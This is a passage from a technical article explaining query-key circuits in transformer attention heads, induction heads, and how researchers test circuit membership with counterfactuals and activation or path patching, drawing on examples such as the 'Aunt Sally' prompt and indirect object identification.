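# Query-key circuits in transformer attention, and why they are hard to verify causally at scale

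## How an attention head chooses where to look

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, processes text as a sequence of small pieces and, at each piece, predicts the next. Good predictions usually depend on earlier text, so units called attention heads carry information from one position to another. Each head performs two separable computations. Its query-key (QK) circuit determines which positions the head draws on, and its output-value (OV) circuit determines what the head copies from them.

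Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) introduced this split in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, an Anthropic study of toy transformers with at most two layers. Since then, the QK circuit has turned out to be the harder half to explain. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues called explaining why models attend where they do the core remaining problem in understanding attention. In their example, a model answering a multiple-choice question has to attend to one of the options, and all the interesting logic lies in how it chooses which one.

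### The residual stream, and what it holds

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in the models of Elhage and colleagues). The transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers, with *d* ranging from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Each position in the text has its own vector, called the residual stream, which the model updates from layer to layer.

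The model then applies a stack of layers. Each layer normally has an attention block, made up of several heads working in parallel, followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position on its own. Every head and MLP takes the current residual stream vector as input and adds its output to it. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the residual stream at any layer therefore equals the original token vector plus the outputs of every head and MLP so far. Because a head's input at each position is a sum, one can ask which earlier component contributed which part.

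From that we know which components contributed to the vector, but not what their contributions mean. Researchers look for meaning in directions in the vector space rather than in the vector's individual numbers, because the architecture gives those numbers no special role. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. From here on, a feature is a direction in this space that stands for some property of the input, such as "this token is a first name". If this idea is right, the vector at a position is roughly a weighted sum of the feature directions active there, and each weight measures how strongly the property is present.

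There seem to be many more features than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap a little, and finding them takes a tool. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that researchers train on a model's internal vectors. Its encoder turns a vector *x* into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each activation by a learned direction and adds up the results. Training minimises the squared difference between *x* and this reconstruction, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations, which pushes the network to use only a few at a time. The outcome is an approximate rewriting:

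x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + constant + error

Here the f's are feature directions and the a's are their activations. The error term matters because whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct still reaches the attention heads.

Barez and colleagues treat it as unproven that models represent concepts as directions and that models pack in more features than they have dimensions. They consider both hypotheses useful in some settings but cite nonlinear counterexamples. They also warn that finding one direction that influences a concept does not show that it is the only representation of that concept. A statement like "the head responds to the aunt feature" therefore depends on a particular dictionary of features as well as on the head.

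### From two vectors to one number

Suppose a head is working at position *i*, the query position, and position *j* is one it may look at, a key position. The head multiplies the residual-stream vector x_i by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and x_j by a matrix W_K to get a key. Both are short vectors, typically of 64 or 128 numbers in the models of Elhage and colleagues; call this length d_head. The attention score is the dot product of the query and the key, divided by the square root of d_head to keep its size moderate:

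score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √d_head

Elhage and colleagues observed that one can skip the query and key altogether. Multiply the two matrices into one, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, and the same number becomes

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / √d_head

The combined matrix W_QK is better for explaining attention scores because it compares two residual-stream vectors directly. A query or key alone has no fixed meaning, since applying the same rotation to all queries and keys leaves every score unchanged. No practical program computes scores from W_QK, though, because the matrix is large and wasteful to store.

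The expression is bilinear, which means it is linear in each of the two vectors separately. If x_i and x_j are each sums of parts, the score is a sum over pairs of parts, one from each vector, so researchers can split a score into contributions from feature pairs. The matrix is *d* by *d*, but its rank cannot exceed d_head because the query and key each have only d_head dimensions. In a model with *d* = 512 and d_head = 32, at most 32 independent directions on each side can affect the score.

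Scores become attention through a function called the softmax:

attention(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / sum of exp(score(i, m)) over all permitted positions m

In an ordinary language model, the permitted positions are *i* and every position before it. The resulting weights for each query position are positive and add up to 1, and together they make up the head's attention pattern. Saying that a head "attends to" or "looks at" a position means that the position has a large weight in this pattern.

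An example will serve from here on. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". Imagine a head working at the second "Aunt" that computes scores of 4, 2 and 1 for "Sally" and two other tokens, and leave the rest of the sentence out. (The prompt is real; the scores are invented.)

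| Key token | Score | exp(score) | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sally" | 4 | 54.6 | 0.84 |
| other token A | 2 | 7.4 | 0.11 |
| other token B | 1 | 2.7 | 0.04 |

The exponentials sum to 64.7, and dividing each by that total gives the last column, which sums to slightly less than 1 because of rounding. The highest-scoring token leads token A by 2 and gets more than seven times as much attention. Scores of 104, 102 and 101 would give the same pattern, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

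The softmax also makes each attention weight depend on the scores of all the positions the head could attend to, while a score involves only one pair of positions. If token B's score rises from 1 to 4 and the score for "Sally" stays at 4, the attention on "Sally" drops from 0.84 to 0.47. Kamath and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, which explains scores. Understanding why a head attended to one token may require understanding why it did not attend to the others.

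### What the head copies

Once the pattern exists, the QK circuit has done its work. The head multiplies each key position's vector by a second combined matrix, W_OV, the product of its output and value weights, and adds the weighted average to the residual stream at the query position:

output(i) = sum over j of attention(i, j) × W_OV x_j

In the example, the head multiplies each vector by W_OV and adds the results at the second "Aunt", with weights of 0.84 for "Sally" and 0.11 and 0.04 for the other two. Of the two matrices, only W_QK affects these weights, and only W_OV affects what the head extracts from each position.

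Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify studying where a head looks separately from what it copies. They run the model once and record all the attention patterns, then run it again with those patterns forced in place. In a model built only of attention heads, and with normalisation set aside, the second run is a linear function of the tokens, so all the nonlinearity is in the patterns. Freezing the patterns removes that nonlinearity, which makes the copying easy to trace but leaves the choice of where to look entirely unexplained.

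In a one-layer model, the heads read only token vectors from the residual stream, so multiplying out W_QK for every pair of vocabulary items gives a complete table of scores, about 2.5 billion entries per head. The split between the QK and OV circuits also causes visible mistakes in these models. Elhage and colleagues found heads that raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Such a head must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its QK circuit matches "in" or "at" with "keep", and its OV circuit then promotes the same continuations whether the query is "in" or "at".

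The algebra separates where a head looks from what it moves, but the two may not be independent in a trained model. Jermyn and colleagues trained auxiliary networks on an 18-layer transformer to learn jointly what information moves and which mixture of heads moves it. When they tied each learned feature to a single head, the networks usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. Other comparisons suggested that where the model looks and what it moves are coupled. Jermyn and colleagues present these results as preliminary, like a lab-meeting report. If the results hold up, one head's QK circuit will often be only part of a computation that several heads perform together.

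### How "Sally" gets its score

The score of 4 still needs an explanation. "Aunt" and "Sally" are different tokens, and nothing in the vector for "Aunt" indicates that Sally is the aunt in this text. A head in the first layer has little information beyond the two tokens and their positions. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) says the task takes two layers because, at the start, the token to copy and the later repeat of its predecessor share no information.

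The solution that transformers learn takes two steps.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head working at "Sally" attends to the position just before it, the first "Aunt". Its OV circuit adds a mark to the residual stream at "Sally" that amounts to "the token before this one was Aunt".
2. In a later layer, an induction head works at the second "Aunt". Its query carries the identity of the current token, "Aunt". Its keys come from vectors that now include the marks, and its W_QK gives a high score when the mark at a key position matches the query's token. "Sally" has the matching mark and gets the high score. The first "Aunt" does not, since the mark there says "visiting". The induction head's OV circuit then copies the identity of "Sally" forward and raises its probability as the next token.

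Elhage and colleagues, who discovered and named induction heads, describe them as computing their keys from tokens shifted one place back. They tested the heads on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English could not help, and the heads still attended to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence.

*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) also gives theoretical support for the need for depth, citing a proof that a single-layer transformer cannot perform the task in general unless its size grows with the length of the text. Training runs are consistent with this. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), an experiment on a synthetic copying task, the first-layer heads became previous-token heads and the second-layer heads became induction heads at about the same training step, just as the model's error fell. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi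 (2026) trained models of one, two and three layers on ordinary text and measured how much a repeated context improved their predictions. The improvement stayed near zero in the one-layer models, while the deeper ones went from almost no induction to strong induction after roughly 8,000 to 24,000 steps.

Attention heads compose when one head's output feeds into another's computation. In key-composition (K-composition), an earlier head's output contributes to a later head's keys, as with the mark at "Sally". In query-composition (Q-composition), it contributes to the later head's query. In value-composition (V-composition), it contributes to the later head's values, which changes what that head copies but not its attention pattern.

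Catruna and Radoi mainly studied diffusion language models, which fill in blanked-out tokens instead of predicting the next one. These models provide a good example of Q-composition. The model cannot see the token at a blank, so an induction head there cannot use that token's identity in its query. An earlier head has to bring in the identity of a neighbouring token first. When Catruna and Radoi split the induction heads' scores by component, the largest term had an earlier head's output in both the query at the blank and the key at the answer.

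A QK circuit has to include the upstream content that the query and key weights read, as well as the weights themselves. The induction head's W_QK matches tokens with marks written by the previous-token head, so without that head it has nothing to match. Working out how far upstream to go is not easy, even in tiny models. Elhage and colleagues estimated K-composition from the weights alone, by multiplying the later head's W_QK by the earlier head's W_OV and comparing the size of the product with the sizes of the two matrices. Their published diagram showed one first-layer head feeding the induction heads. They later found a bug in their code, and the corrected diagram shows more composition, with two of the induction heads also drawing on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

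In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kamath and colleagues found both steps of the mechanism for the "Aunt Sally" prompt, but neither in textbook form. The heads that carry "Aunt" to "Sally" give high scores when a first name attends to an earlier title such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", so they respond to more than position. The heads that later pick out "Sally" seem to combine a general match on names with a specific match on the names of aunts and uncles. A longer prompt, "Aunt Mary Sue … Aunt Mary", produced the classic match between "Mary" and "token after Mary", as well as the match on aunts and uncles.

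### Where a single matrix falls short

The formula with one W_QK leaves out several things that real models contain. Some of them are easy to put back.

Many models add constant vectors, called biases, to queries and keys, which adds extra terms to the attention score. The terms that do not involve the key position's vector are the same for every candidate, so the softmax cancels them. The remaining extra term is the product of the query's bias with the key, which makes the head favor certain tokens whatever the query position contains. This term can matter in practice. In the "Aunt Mary Sue" case, Kamath and colleagues saw a constant query-side term interacting with name features, as if the heads generally favored names.

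Before a layer reads the residual stream, a typical transformer normalises the vector by subtracting its mean, dividing by its standard deviation, and applying a learned rescaling. Elhage and colleagues show that the neighbouring weights can absorb every step except the division. The divisor depends on the entire vector, so removing one contribution changes the scale of all the others.

Researchers either hold the divisor fixed at its value for the prompt or avoid using it. Catruna and Radoi replaced it with a constant and briefly retrained their models. Overall prediction quality barely changed, but the two-layer model's induction score fell from 4.13 to 3.67, so the simplified model only approximates the original. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) approximates each first-layer key in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, as a token part plus a position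 part, which normalisation would otherwise mix together. This typically moved about 5 percent of the attention to different positions. That error is small, but Gibson measured it on six heads that spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on content. It might be larger for a head that picks out a single token.

Barez and colleagues mention Grouped Query Attention, a variant used in Meta's Llama 3, in which several heads share the same key weights. Changing those weights to test one head therefore changes the others too.

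The largest departure comes from rotary position embeddings, a common way of telling a model how far apart two tokens are. The model divides the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and turns each pair, like the hand of a clock, by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some pairs turn quickly, by a full radian per token, and others thousands of times more slowly. When the model takes the dot product, only the difference between the two angles remains, and the score, in the form given by *AdaRoPE* (2026), becomes

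score(i, j) = queryᵀ R key / √d_head

where R is a rotation that depends only on the distance from *i* to *j*. Written in terms of the residual stream, as in *Performance-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers* (2025), the matrix in the middle is W_Qᵀ R W_K, and there is a different one for every distance.

Rotation can change which key a head prefers, even with a single pair of coordinates. For a query of (1, 0), the unrotated keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1 and 0, so the head prefers the first. At a distance that turns both keys a quarter-circle clockwise, they score 0 and 1, so it prefers the second. Real heads add up the scores from many such pairs, most of which turn slowly, so the matching rule may stay nearly constant over short distances. But a claim that a rotary head matches "Aunt" with "token after Aunt" strictly applies only to some range of distances. Evidence from "Sally" ten tokens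 back does not necessarily apply to "Sally" a thousand tokens back.

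## What it means to belong to a query-key circuit

Researchers who write that "the aunt feature is part of this head's QK circuit" may mean any of at least five claims, and good evidence for one can leave the next undecided. The table lists these claims for a head that attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", starting with the least demanding.

| Claim | Test it needs | What can still be false |
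|---|---|---|
| The head attends to "Sally" | Record the attention pattern, and state what weight counts as attending | That the aunt feature has anything to do with it |
| The feature contributes to the score | Split the score into terms and read off the feature's term | That the pattern would differ without the term |
| Removing the term changes this head's pattern, all else fixed | Subtract the term from the scores and redo the softmax | That the rest of the model would respond to the change, or that the head's output matters |
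| Removing it in the running model changes the pattern or the answer | Intervene during the run and measure the pattern, the answer, or both | That the same happens on another prompt |
| The effect holds over a stated range of prompts | Repeat the intervention on prompts from that range that played no part in finding the feature | That it holds outside the range |

Each claim takes more work to establish than the one above it, but a feature can pass a harder test and still fail an easier one. For example, a feature that lowers a competing token's score can determine whether the head attends to "Sally" without contributing to the score for "Sally".

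### Terms that change nothing

Take the invented scores of 4, 2 and 1 again, and suppose that 3 of the 4 points for "Sally" come from a match between aunt features. The remaining point comes from something present at every position, perhaps a feature meaning "this text is in English", so the other two tokens get that point as well. Both terms contribute to the score. To find out whether they matter to the pattern, one subtracts a term wherever it occurs and computes the softmax again:

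new attention(i, j) = exp(score(i, j) − term(i, j)) / sum of exp(score(i, m) − term(i, m)) over all permitted positions m

Without the constant, the scores are 3, 1 and 0, and the attention on "Sally" is still 0.84. Without the match, they are 1, 2 and 1, and the attention on "Sally" falls to 0.21. The size of a term is therefore a poor guide to its effect on attention. Kamath and colleagues list the terms of a score in order of magnitude, and a shared feature that added 30 to every key's score would top that list without affecting where the head attends.

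This calculation is a local counterfactual. It computes what one head would have done with slightly different inputs while the rest of the model stayed the same, so it needs only numbers recorded in a single run. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) automates it in a procedure called ACC++. For one head and one pair of positions, ACC++ splits the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components, then splits each output into the directions that the head's W_QK can read. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate. ACC++ ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight between the two positions and removes them in order, starting with the largest. After each removal it recomputes the head's whole row of attention weights, and it stops when the chosen weight drops below a threshold.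 The removed candidates are the members of the circuit.

The ranking already accounts for constant contributions. For each candidate, the estimate compares what it adds at the chosen key with the attention-weighted average of what it adds across all keys. If the candidate adds the same amount at every key, the difference is exactly zero.

An earlier version of the method used a linear stand-in for the softmax and produced much larger circuits. Franco and colleagues compared the two versions on indirect object identification, a task in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with "Mary". In Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, the average circuit shrank from 7,086 connections in the earlier version to 215 in the new one. The softmax accounts for only part of this reduction, because the new version also defines its candidates more finely.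 Still, many of the old members could be removed without stopping the head from attending.

A head "attends" to a token if it gives that token more attention weight than a chosen threshold. Franco and colleagues set the threshold at *k* divided by the number of positions available to the head, with *k* between 1.5 and 2.5, because the distribution of attention weights bends in that range in the three models they examined. They describe this as a heuristic. At *k* = 2.5 and 20 available positions, the threshold is 0.125, or two and a half times an equal share. A lower *k* produces larger circuits, so whether a component belongs to a circuit can depend on *k*.

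A local counterfactual also has to specify which positions lose the term. When ACC++ tests a key-side candidate, it removes the candidate at every position the head could attend to, while Kamath and colleagues removed their aunt feature only at "Sally". These choices can give different results. Suppose the text also mentioned an Aunt Mary, and the aunt match added 3 points to each name's score. Removing the match everywhere would leave the difference between the two scores unchanged, but removing it only at "Sally" would move much of the attention to "Mary".

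### Two features that can each do the job

Now suppose the scores are 12, 2 and 1, and two separate features each supply 5 of the 12 points for "Sally". Removing either feature lowers the score to 7, but the attention on "Sally" is still 0.99. Removing both lowers the score to 2 and the attention to 0.42.

With scores of 12, 2 and 1, the softmax gives "Sally" odds of about 16,000 to 1 against the other two tokens combined. Subtracting 5 from the "Sally" score divides those odds by e⁵, or about 148. Doing this once leaves odds of 109 to 1, so "Sally" still gets nearly all the attention. Subtracting another 5 lowers the odds to about 0.7 to 1.

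Whether each of the two features belongs to the circuit depends on whether membership means necessity or sufficiency. Neither feature is necessary, because the head still attends well to "Sally" when only one is removed. Each is sufficient when combined with the 2 points that come from elsewhere. With both features removed, restoring either one raises the attention from 0.42 back to 0.99. A researcher who tested the features one at a time for necessity would report that neither belongs, although together they supply 10 of the 12 points.

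The answer changes again if a competing token's score increases. In the last column below, token A's score rises from 2 to 9, while everything about "Sally" stays the same.

| Features present | Score for "Sally" | Attention on "Sally", token A at 2 | Attention on "Sally", token A at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 12 | 0.9999 | 0.95 |
| One | 7 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| Neither | 2 | 0.42 | 0.001 |

Against the strong rival, both features are necessary, so neither is sufficient alone. The features supply the same 5 points as before, so the split of the score for "Sally" is the same in both cases. Likewise, whether the head needs both matches in the "Aunt Mary Sue" prompt or just either one also depends on the scores of the other tokens.

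A workable definition has to apply to sets of features. ACC++ in effect uses such a definition, because it removes candidates until the attention falls below a threshold. With three positions and *k* = 1.5, the threshold is 0.5, so in the original example it would remove the first feature, find the attention still at 0.99, remove the second, and return both. This shows that removing the whole set is enough to break the attention, but not that every feature in the set is needed or that features outside it contribute nothing. The procedure is greedy and follows a fixed ranking, so it may miss a smaller set, and it leaves out a modest contributor if the attention falls below the threshold before the procedure reaches that feature.

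### Terms that hold a rival down

In the earlier example with scores of 4, 2 and 1, token A could be a place name whose score of 2 comes from two interactions. A general match on names adds 6, and an interaction between "looking for a person" in the query and "place" in the key subtracts 4. The second interaction contributes nothing to the score for "Sally", but removing it raises token A's score to 6 and lowers the attention on "Sally" from 0.84 to 0.12. This drop is larger than the one from removing the aunt match.

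Decomposing only the score for "Sally" misses this term, and a long text may contain thousands of competing tokens to check. Kamath and colleagues compute negative terms at every position but still have to inspect them manually to find the inhibitory ones that matter.

Franco and colleagues describe an example in GPT-2 Small with the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Head 9.9, in layer 9, attends from "to" to "Kelly". Four earlier heads each write the same feature at "Kelly", which a language model, using sample texts, labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Another earlier head, 8.6, writes this feature at "to", which Franco and colleagues interpret as suppressing "Jack". They treat the automatic labels as suggestive.

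One could equally say that head 8.6 promotes "Kelly", because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. Raising one key's score by 3 points produces the same attention pattern as lowering all the others by 3. Suppression is a distinct effect only when a term lowers the scores of some competing keys but not others, as it does with the place name.

### From one head to the running model

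A local counterfactual predicts one head's attention pattern after a feature is removed, assuming nothing else changes. Whether that prediction holds when the model runs depends partly on where one removes the feature.

If an intervention changes only the input to this head's query or key weights, the outputs of earlier layers stay the same. The head's new pattern then matches the local calculation, provided both treat normalisation in the same way, and the intervention adds information only about the effect on later layers. Removing the feature at the component that writes it also affects the components in between. They may write something different into the residual stream, and the head's pattern may no longer match the prediction. An upstream component can fail the local test but pass this upstream removal test if it influences the head only through a component in between.

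Kamath and colleagues made the narrower kind of change on the "Aunt Sally" prompt. They chose the heads that carried the most information from "Sally" to the second "Aunt", roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads, and scaled the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" up or down only within those heads' QK circuits. When they removed the features, Claude 3.5 Haiku offered generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally". This is evidence that the features affect the model's answer through where the heads attend, but it applies only to the heads as a group. Kamath and colleagues suspect that they had to change so many heads because others compensate. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they were not steering, they got the same effect by steering fewer than half as many.

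A head can also pass every test of its attention pattern without affecting the answer. For example, a head might put 0.84 of its attention on "Sally" because of the aunt match, while its OV circuit writes a vector that no later component uses. Removing the match cuts that attention to 0.21 in both the local calculation and the running model, but the model still outputs "Sally". The aunt feature belongs to that head's QK circuit but does not affect the model's answer through that head. Researchers who claim that a feature belongs to a QK circuit therefore need to state which outcome they mean, such as the head's attention or the model's answer.

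Franco and colleagues use ACC++ to select members by their effect on attention alone. In separate experiments, they removed or amplified selected members while the model ran and measured how well it still identified the indirect object. Performance often changed measurably, and much more than when they changed randomly chosen directions. But it did not always change, so this result is weaker than the one for attention, where every set of members meets the selection criterion by construction.

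### Heads found by watching, and heads found by intervening

Observing attention patterns takes much less compute than intervening on heads, so it would be useful if both methods identified the same heads. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma et al., 2026) compares the two methods in Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model whose language part has 1,152 attention heads.

Their images are strips of four panels, each with a shape and a letter in it, and the question is of the form "What is the letter inside the star?" The model has to find the star and then read the letter. To separate the two steps, Gandikota and colleagues paired each run with another that had the shapes in a different order, used different letters, and asked about a different shape, say the heart. They copied internal values from the second run into the first and looked at which letter came out. They designed the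 pairs so that each kind of copied information would lead to a different letter:

- If a head's query at the word "star" carries the request, copying in the query from the heart run should make the model give the letter inside the heart in its own image.
- If the keys carry the layout, letting the head read the other image's keys should make the model give the letter from the panel where the other image has its star.
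- If the model copies the other run's answer outright, it should give a letter that its own image does not contain.

They tested each head individually on 200 pairs, used 100 more to decide how many heads to keep, and tested the selection on another 500. Copying the queries of the best 8 heads produced the predicted letter in 81.0 percent of cases, and swapping the keys of the best 8 heads for keys did so in 83.1 percent. Doing both at once, which involved 10 different heads, switched the model's choice to the other run's panel in 95.0 percent. A third search, which copied whole head outputs, selected 16 heads and succeeded in 85.9 percent. Equal numbers of random heads from the same layers succeeded in at most 0.1 percent. The three selections overlap and together contain 18 heads, which match the word to the picture.

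These results are about heads. Copying an entire query shows that a head's query affects the answer, but it does not identify which feature in the query causes the effect.

The comparison list came from earlier work by Gandikota and Bau, who ranked heads by how much they attended to the comic-strip panel the model was describing. Of the 18 matching heads, 3 were in the top 100 of that ranking. A random draw of 18 heads would include 1.6 of the top 100 on average, and 3 or more about one time in five.

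Attention patterns can still give some information about causal roles. The same published list included 23 of the 32 "gaze heads" in its top 100, against 2.8 expected by chance. These heads, which Gandikota and colleagues also found by intervention, read the letter once the model has located the panel. The list records where heads attend while the model is producing a description. The gaze heads act at that stage, whereas the matching heads act earlier, at the shape word in the question.

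The change in task accounts for part of the gap. When Gandikota and colleagues recomputed the attention ranking on their own strips, 6 of the 18 matching heads made the top 100, which would happen by chance less than one time in 200, but the other 12 were still missing. Measuring attention at the right word might help, but perhaps not by much. On longer strips with the requested shape in four of six panels, 79.6 percent of the 18 heads' image attention at the shape word went to those four panels, compared with 67 percent for an even spread.

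When the model lists several letters, it chooses the next panel at the comma. In another experiment, Gandikota and colleagues ranked heads by how strongly their attention at the comma shifted from the other matching panels to the next one to be named. They also ranked heads by how much silencing each one weakened the model's preference for the correct next letter. Silencing the top 4 to 64 heads of either ranking left the next letter unchanged in 87.1 to 99.0 percent of cases. So even the heads whose attention shifts most strongly to the next panel are usually not needed to choose it. Either their output does not affect the choice or other heads supply the same information. Gandikota and colleagues favour the second explanation, in which the choice is spread over many heads.

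Like the two 5-point features, the heads that passed the copying tests are sufficient to redirect the answer but mostly unnecessary for producing it. Preventing all 18 matching heads from attending to the image at the shape word left 84.9 percent of answers correct, while blocking every head at that word left 40.4 percent correct.

The redundancy is almost complete for reading the letter, which the model can do at the last token before the answer or at the tokens between the shape word and that last token. Blocking all heads at the last token from attending to the image left 98.5 percent of answers intact, and blocking the tokens in between left 96.4 percent intact. Blocking those in-between tokens and the 32 gaze heads together left 2.6 percent intact. A study that tried only the first two interventions would have found no place where the model needed to read the letter.

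### How far a claim reaches

All the evidence about "Aunt Sally" comes from one prompt. Kamath and colleagues say the roles they give to heads apply to the prompt under study, and they do not expect a head to play only that role on other prompts.

Franco and colleagues measured how much a circuit can vary within what looks like one task. They traced a separate circuit for each indirect-object prompt that the model answered correctly, using 15 wordings and both orders of the two names, and then grouped the circuits by how many connections they shared. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, another small model, they fell into more groups, which followed the wording. Head 9.9 appears in both of GPT-2's groups but reads different information in each. When the recipient comes second, as "Kelly" does, the circuit relies on the "second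 item in a parallel pair" feature. When the recipient comes first, that feature would point to the wrong person, and the head receives more general cues about repeated structure. The feature therefore belongs to head 9.9's QK circuit for only one name order, even though the head is in the circuit for both.

A claim about a range of prompts needs a description of the range, a success rate, and tests on prompts that the search did not use. The strip experiments have all three, but only for pairs of questions that the model answered correctly before any intervention. Gandikota and colleagues then tested the same heads, without a new search, on questions about colours, drawn objects, shapes with two attributes, and panels with words in place of letters. Copying the queries still moved the request in 82 to 99 percent of cases.

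Having the model list the letters of several panels that all contained the shape was a smaller change to the question, but it had a much larger effect. Swapping the keys at the shape word then moved the first answer in only 9.9 percent of cases, and a new search over all heads raised that to only 10.8 percent. On such prompts, the last token before the answer can match the question to the image by itself.

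How necessary the heads were also depended on the size of the model. Gandikota and colleagues searched for matching heads separately in each of four sizes of Qwen3-VL and blocked them from attending to the image at the shape word. Accuracy fell from 93 to 12 percent in the smallest model, which has 2 billion parameters. The versions with 4 and 8 billion kept 57.5 and 84.9 percent, and the one with 32 billion kept every answer. In all four sizes, copying the outputs of these heads redirected the answer in at least 85 percent of cases.

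## Testing a query-key circuit by intervention, and what it costs

A recorded attention pattern shows where a head attended, but not whether the model's answer would have changed if the head had attended elsewhere. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review early studies in which researchers drastically altered attention patterns without changing the predictions. Testing what a pattern does requires changing it while the model runs. The usual technique is activation patching, which copies an internal value from a run on one prompt into a run on another.

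### One patch, step by step

Suppose we want to test whether a head attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" because its query carries the identity of "Aunt".

1. Choose a contrasting prompt, such as the same text with "Doctor" in place of the second "Aunt". If both words are single tokens, every position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other.
2. Run the model on both prompts and save the head's queries, keys and values.
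3. Run the original prompt again. At this head, replace the query at the last position with the one saved from the "Doctor" run, and leave the keys and values alone.
4. Recompute the head's scores for that position and apply the softmax.
5. Let the rest of the model run normally on the head's new output.
6. Compare the attention on "Sally" and the model's answer with those of the original run.

If the patch removes the whole aunt match, the attention on "Sally" falls to 0.21, as in the local counterfactual. To measure the effect on the answer, researchers usually look at logits, the raw numbers a model gives each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. The logit of "Sally" minus the logit of another name can reveal an effect too small to change the model's top answer. Every later patch on the same pair of prompts can reuse the two runs from step 2, so each further test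 requires one more run.

The copying can also go the other way. Putting the "Aunt" query into the "Doctor" run shows whether that query is enough to restore the attention on "Sally", while removing it from the original run shows whether it is necessary. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study of faster patching methods, treats both directions as valid.

### Separating where a head looks from what it copies

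Many studies patch a head's whole output, which is simpler but cannot isolate the QK circuit. The output is a weighted average of what the head extracts from each position. It can change because the weights changed, or because the content at the same positions changed. Patching the three inputs separately tells these cases apart:

- A new query can change the attention pattern, but only for the position that is looking. What the head would extract from each position stays the same.
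- A new key can change how much attention one position receives from itself and from every later position. Again, the content stays the same.
- A new value changes what the head extracts from a position and leaves the pattern alone.

A strong effect from patching queries or keys is evidence about the QK circuit, and one from patching values is evidence about the OV circuit. Some interventions mix the two kinds of evidence, even when they act on a single route between positions. For example, *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) describes an experiment that replaces a token's keys and values together. This shows that the answer depends on something the route carries, but not whether the new content matters because it changes how much attention the token receives or because it changes what is copied from the token.

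Grouped Query Attention makes it harder to intervene on a single head, because overwriting a key for one head changes it for every head that shares it. Gandikota and colleagues avoid this in Qwen3-VL-8B, where four heads share each set of keys, by leaving the stored keys untouched and recomputing only the chosen head's scores with the keys from the other run. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) instead patches each head's output, which is never shared. This is easier, but it mixes QK and OV effects again.

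### The contrast decides what a patch can show

Patching has no effect where the two runs hold the same value. The "Doctor" prompt differs from the original only in its last token, which cannot affect earlier positions. The key at "Sally" is therefore identical in both runs, so patching it does nothing, even if the head depends heavily on it. Testing the key requires changing the first "Aunt" to "Doctor" instead, so that the mark at "Sally" indicates that the previous token was "Doctor".

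Even then, the test covers only part of the match. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the heads that pick out "Sally" also seem to match on names in general. Since a name is also expected after "Doctor", this contrast would leave much of that match unchanged.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues faced the same choice in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. Their prompts are sentences like the one about Mary and John, in which the answer is the name that occurs only once. For the contrast, they replaced the names in the sentence with three unrelated ones, so that no name occurs twice. If they had used other sentences of the original type, both runs would have contained a repeated name, and patching could not have removed that information.

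A contrast between prompts can also change more than the feature being tested. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, compared prompts containing 50 copies of the symbol B and 150 of C with prompts containing the reverse, and measured how the model's preference between two answer words shifted. They point out that changing the counts also moves the symbols to different positions, so the design does not separate counting from every effect of position.

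Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, regard the work of writing such pairs as the practical bottleneck that has largely limited circuit discovery to a few standard tasks. Their software library, CircuitKIT (July 2026), offers thirteen methods for finding circuits, eleven of which need contrasting pairs. The library can generate the second prompt, for instance by replacing one person's name with another. By default, it then discards any pair whose prompts differ in length, because the methods compare the runs position by position. Automatic generation makes new data easier to study, but someone still has to decide whether the swap changes the property in question and little else.

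### Isolating one upstream writer

A successful query patch shows that something in the query matters, but the query is built from the outputs of many earlier components. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test these components one at a time.

They had already found a few late heads, called Name Movers, that attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. To find out what directs this attention, they took each earlier head in turn and replaced its output with the one from the contrasting prompt, but only in the input to the Name Movers' queries. They kept the other heads' contributions to those queries, and the Name Movers' keys and values, as they were in the original run. MLPs between the two heads could respond to the change, but the effect could not travel through a third head. The Name Movers and everything after them then ran normally.

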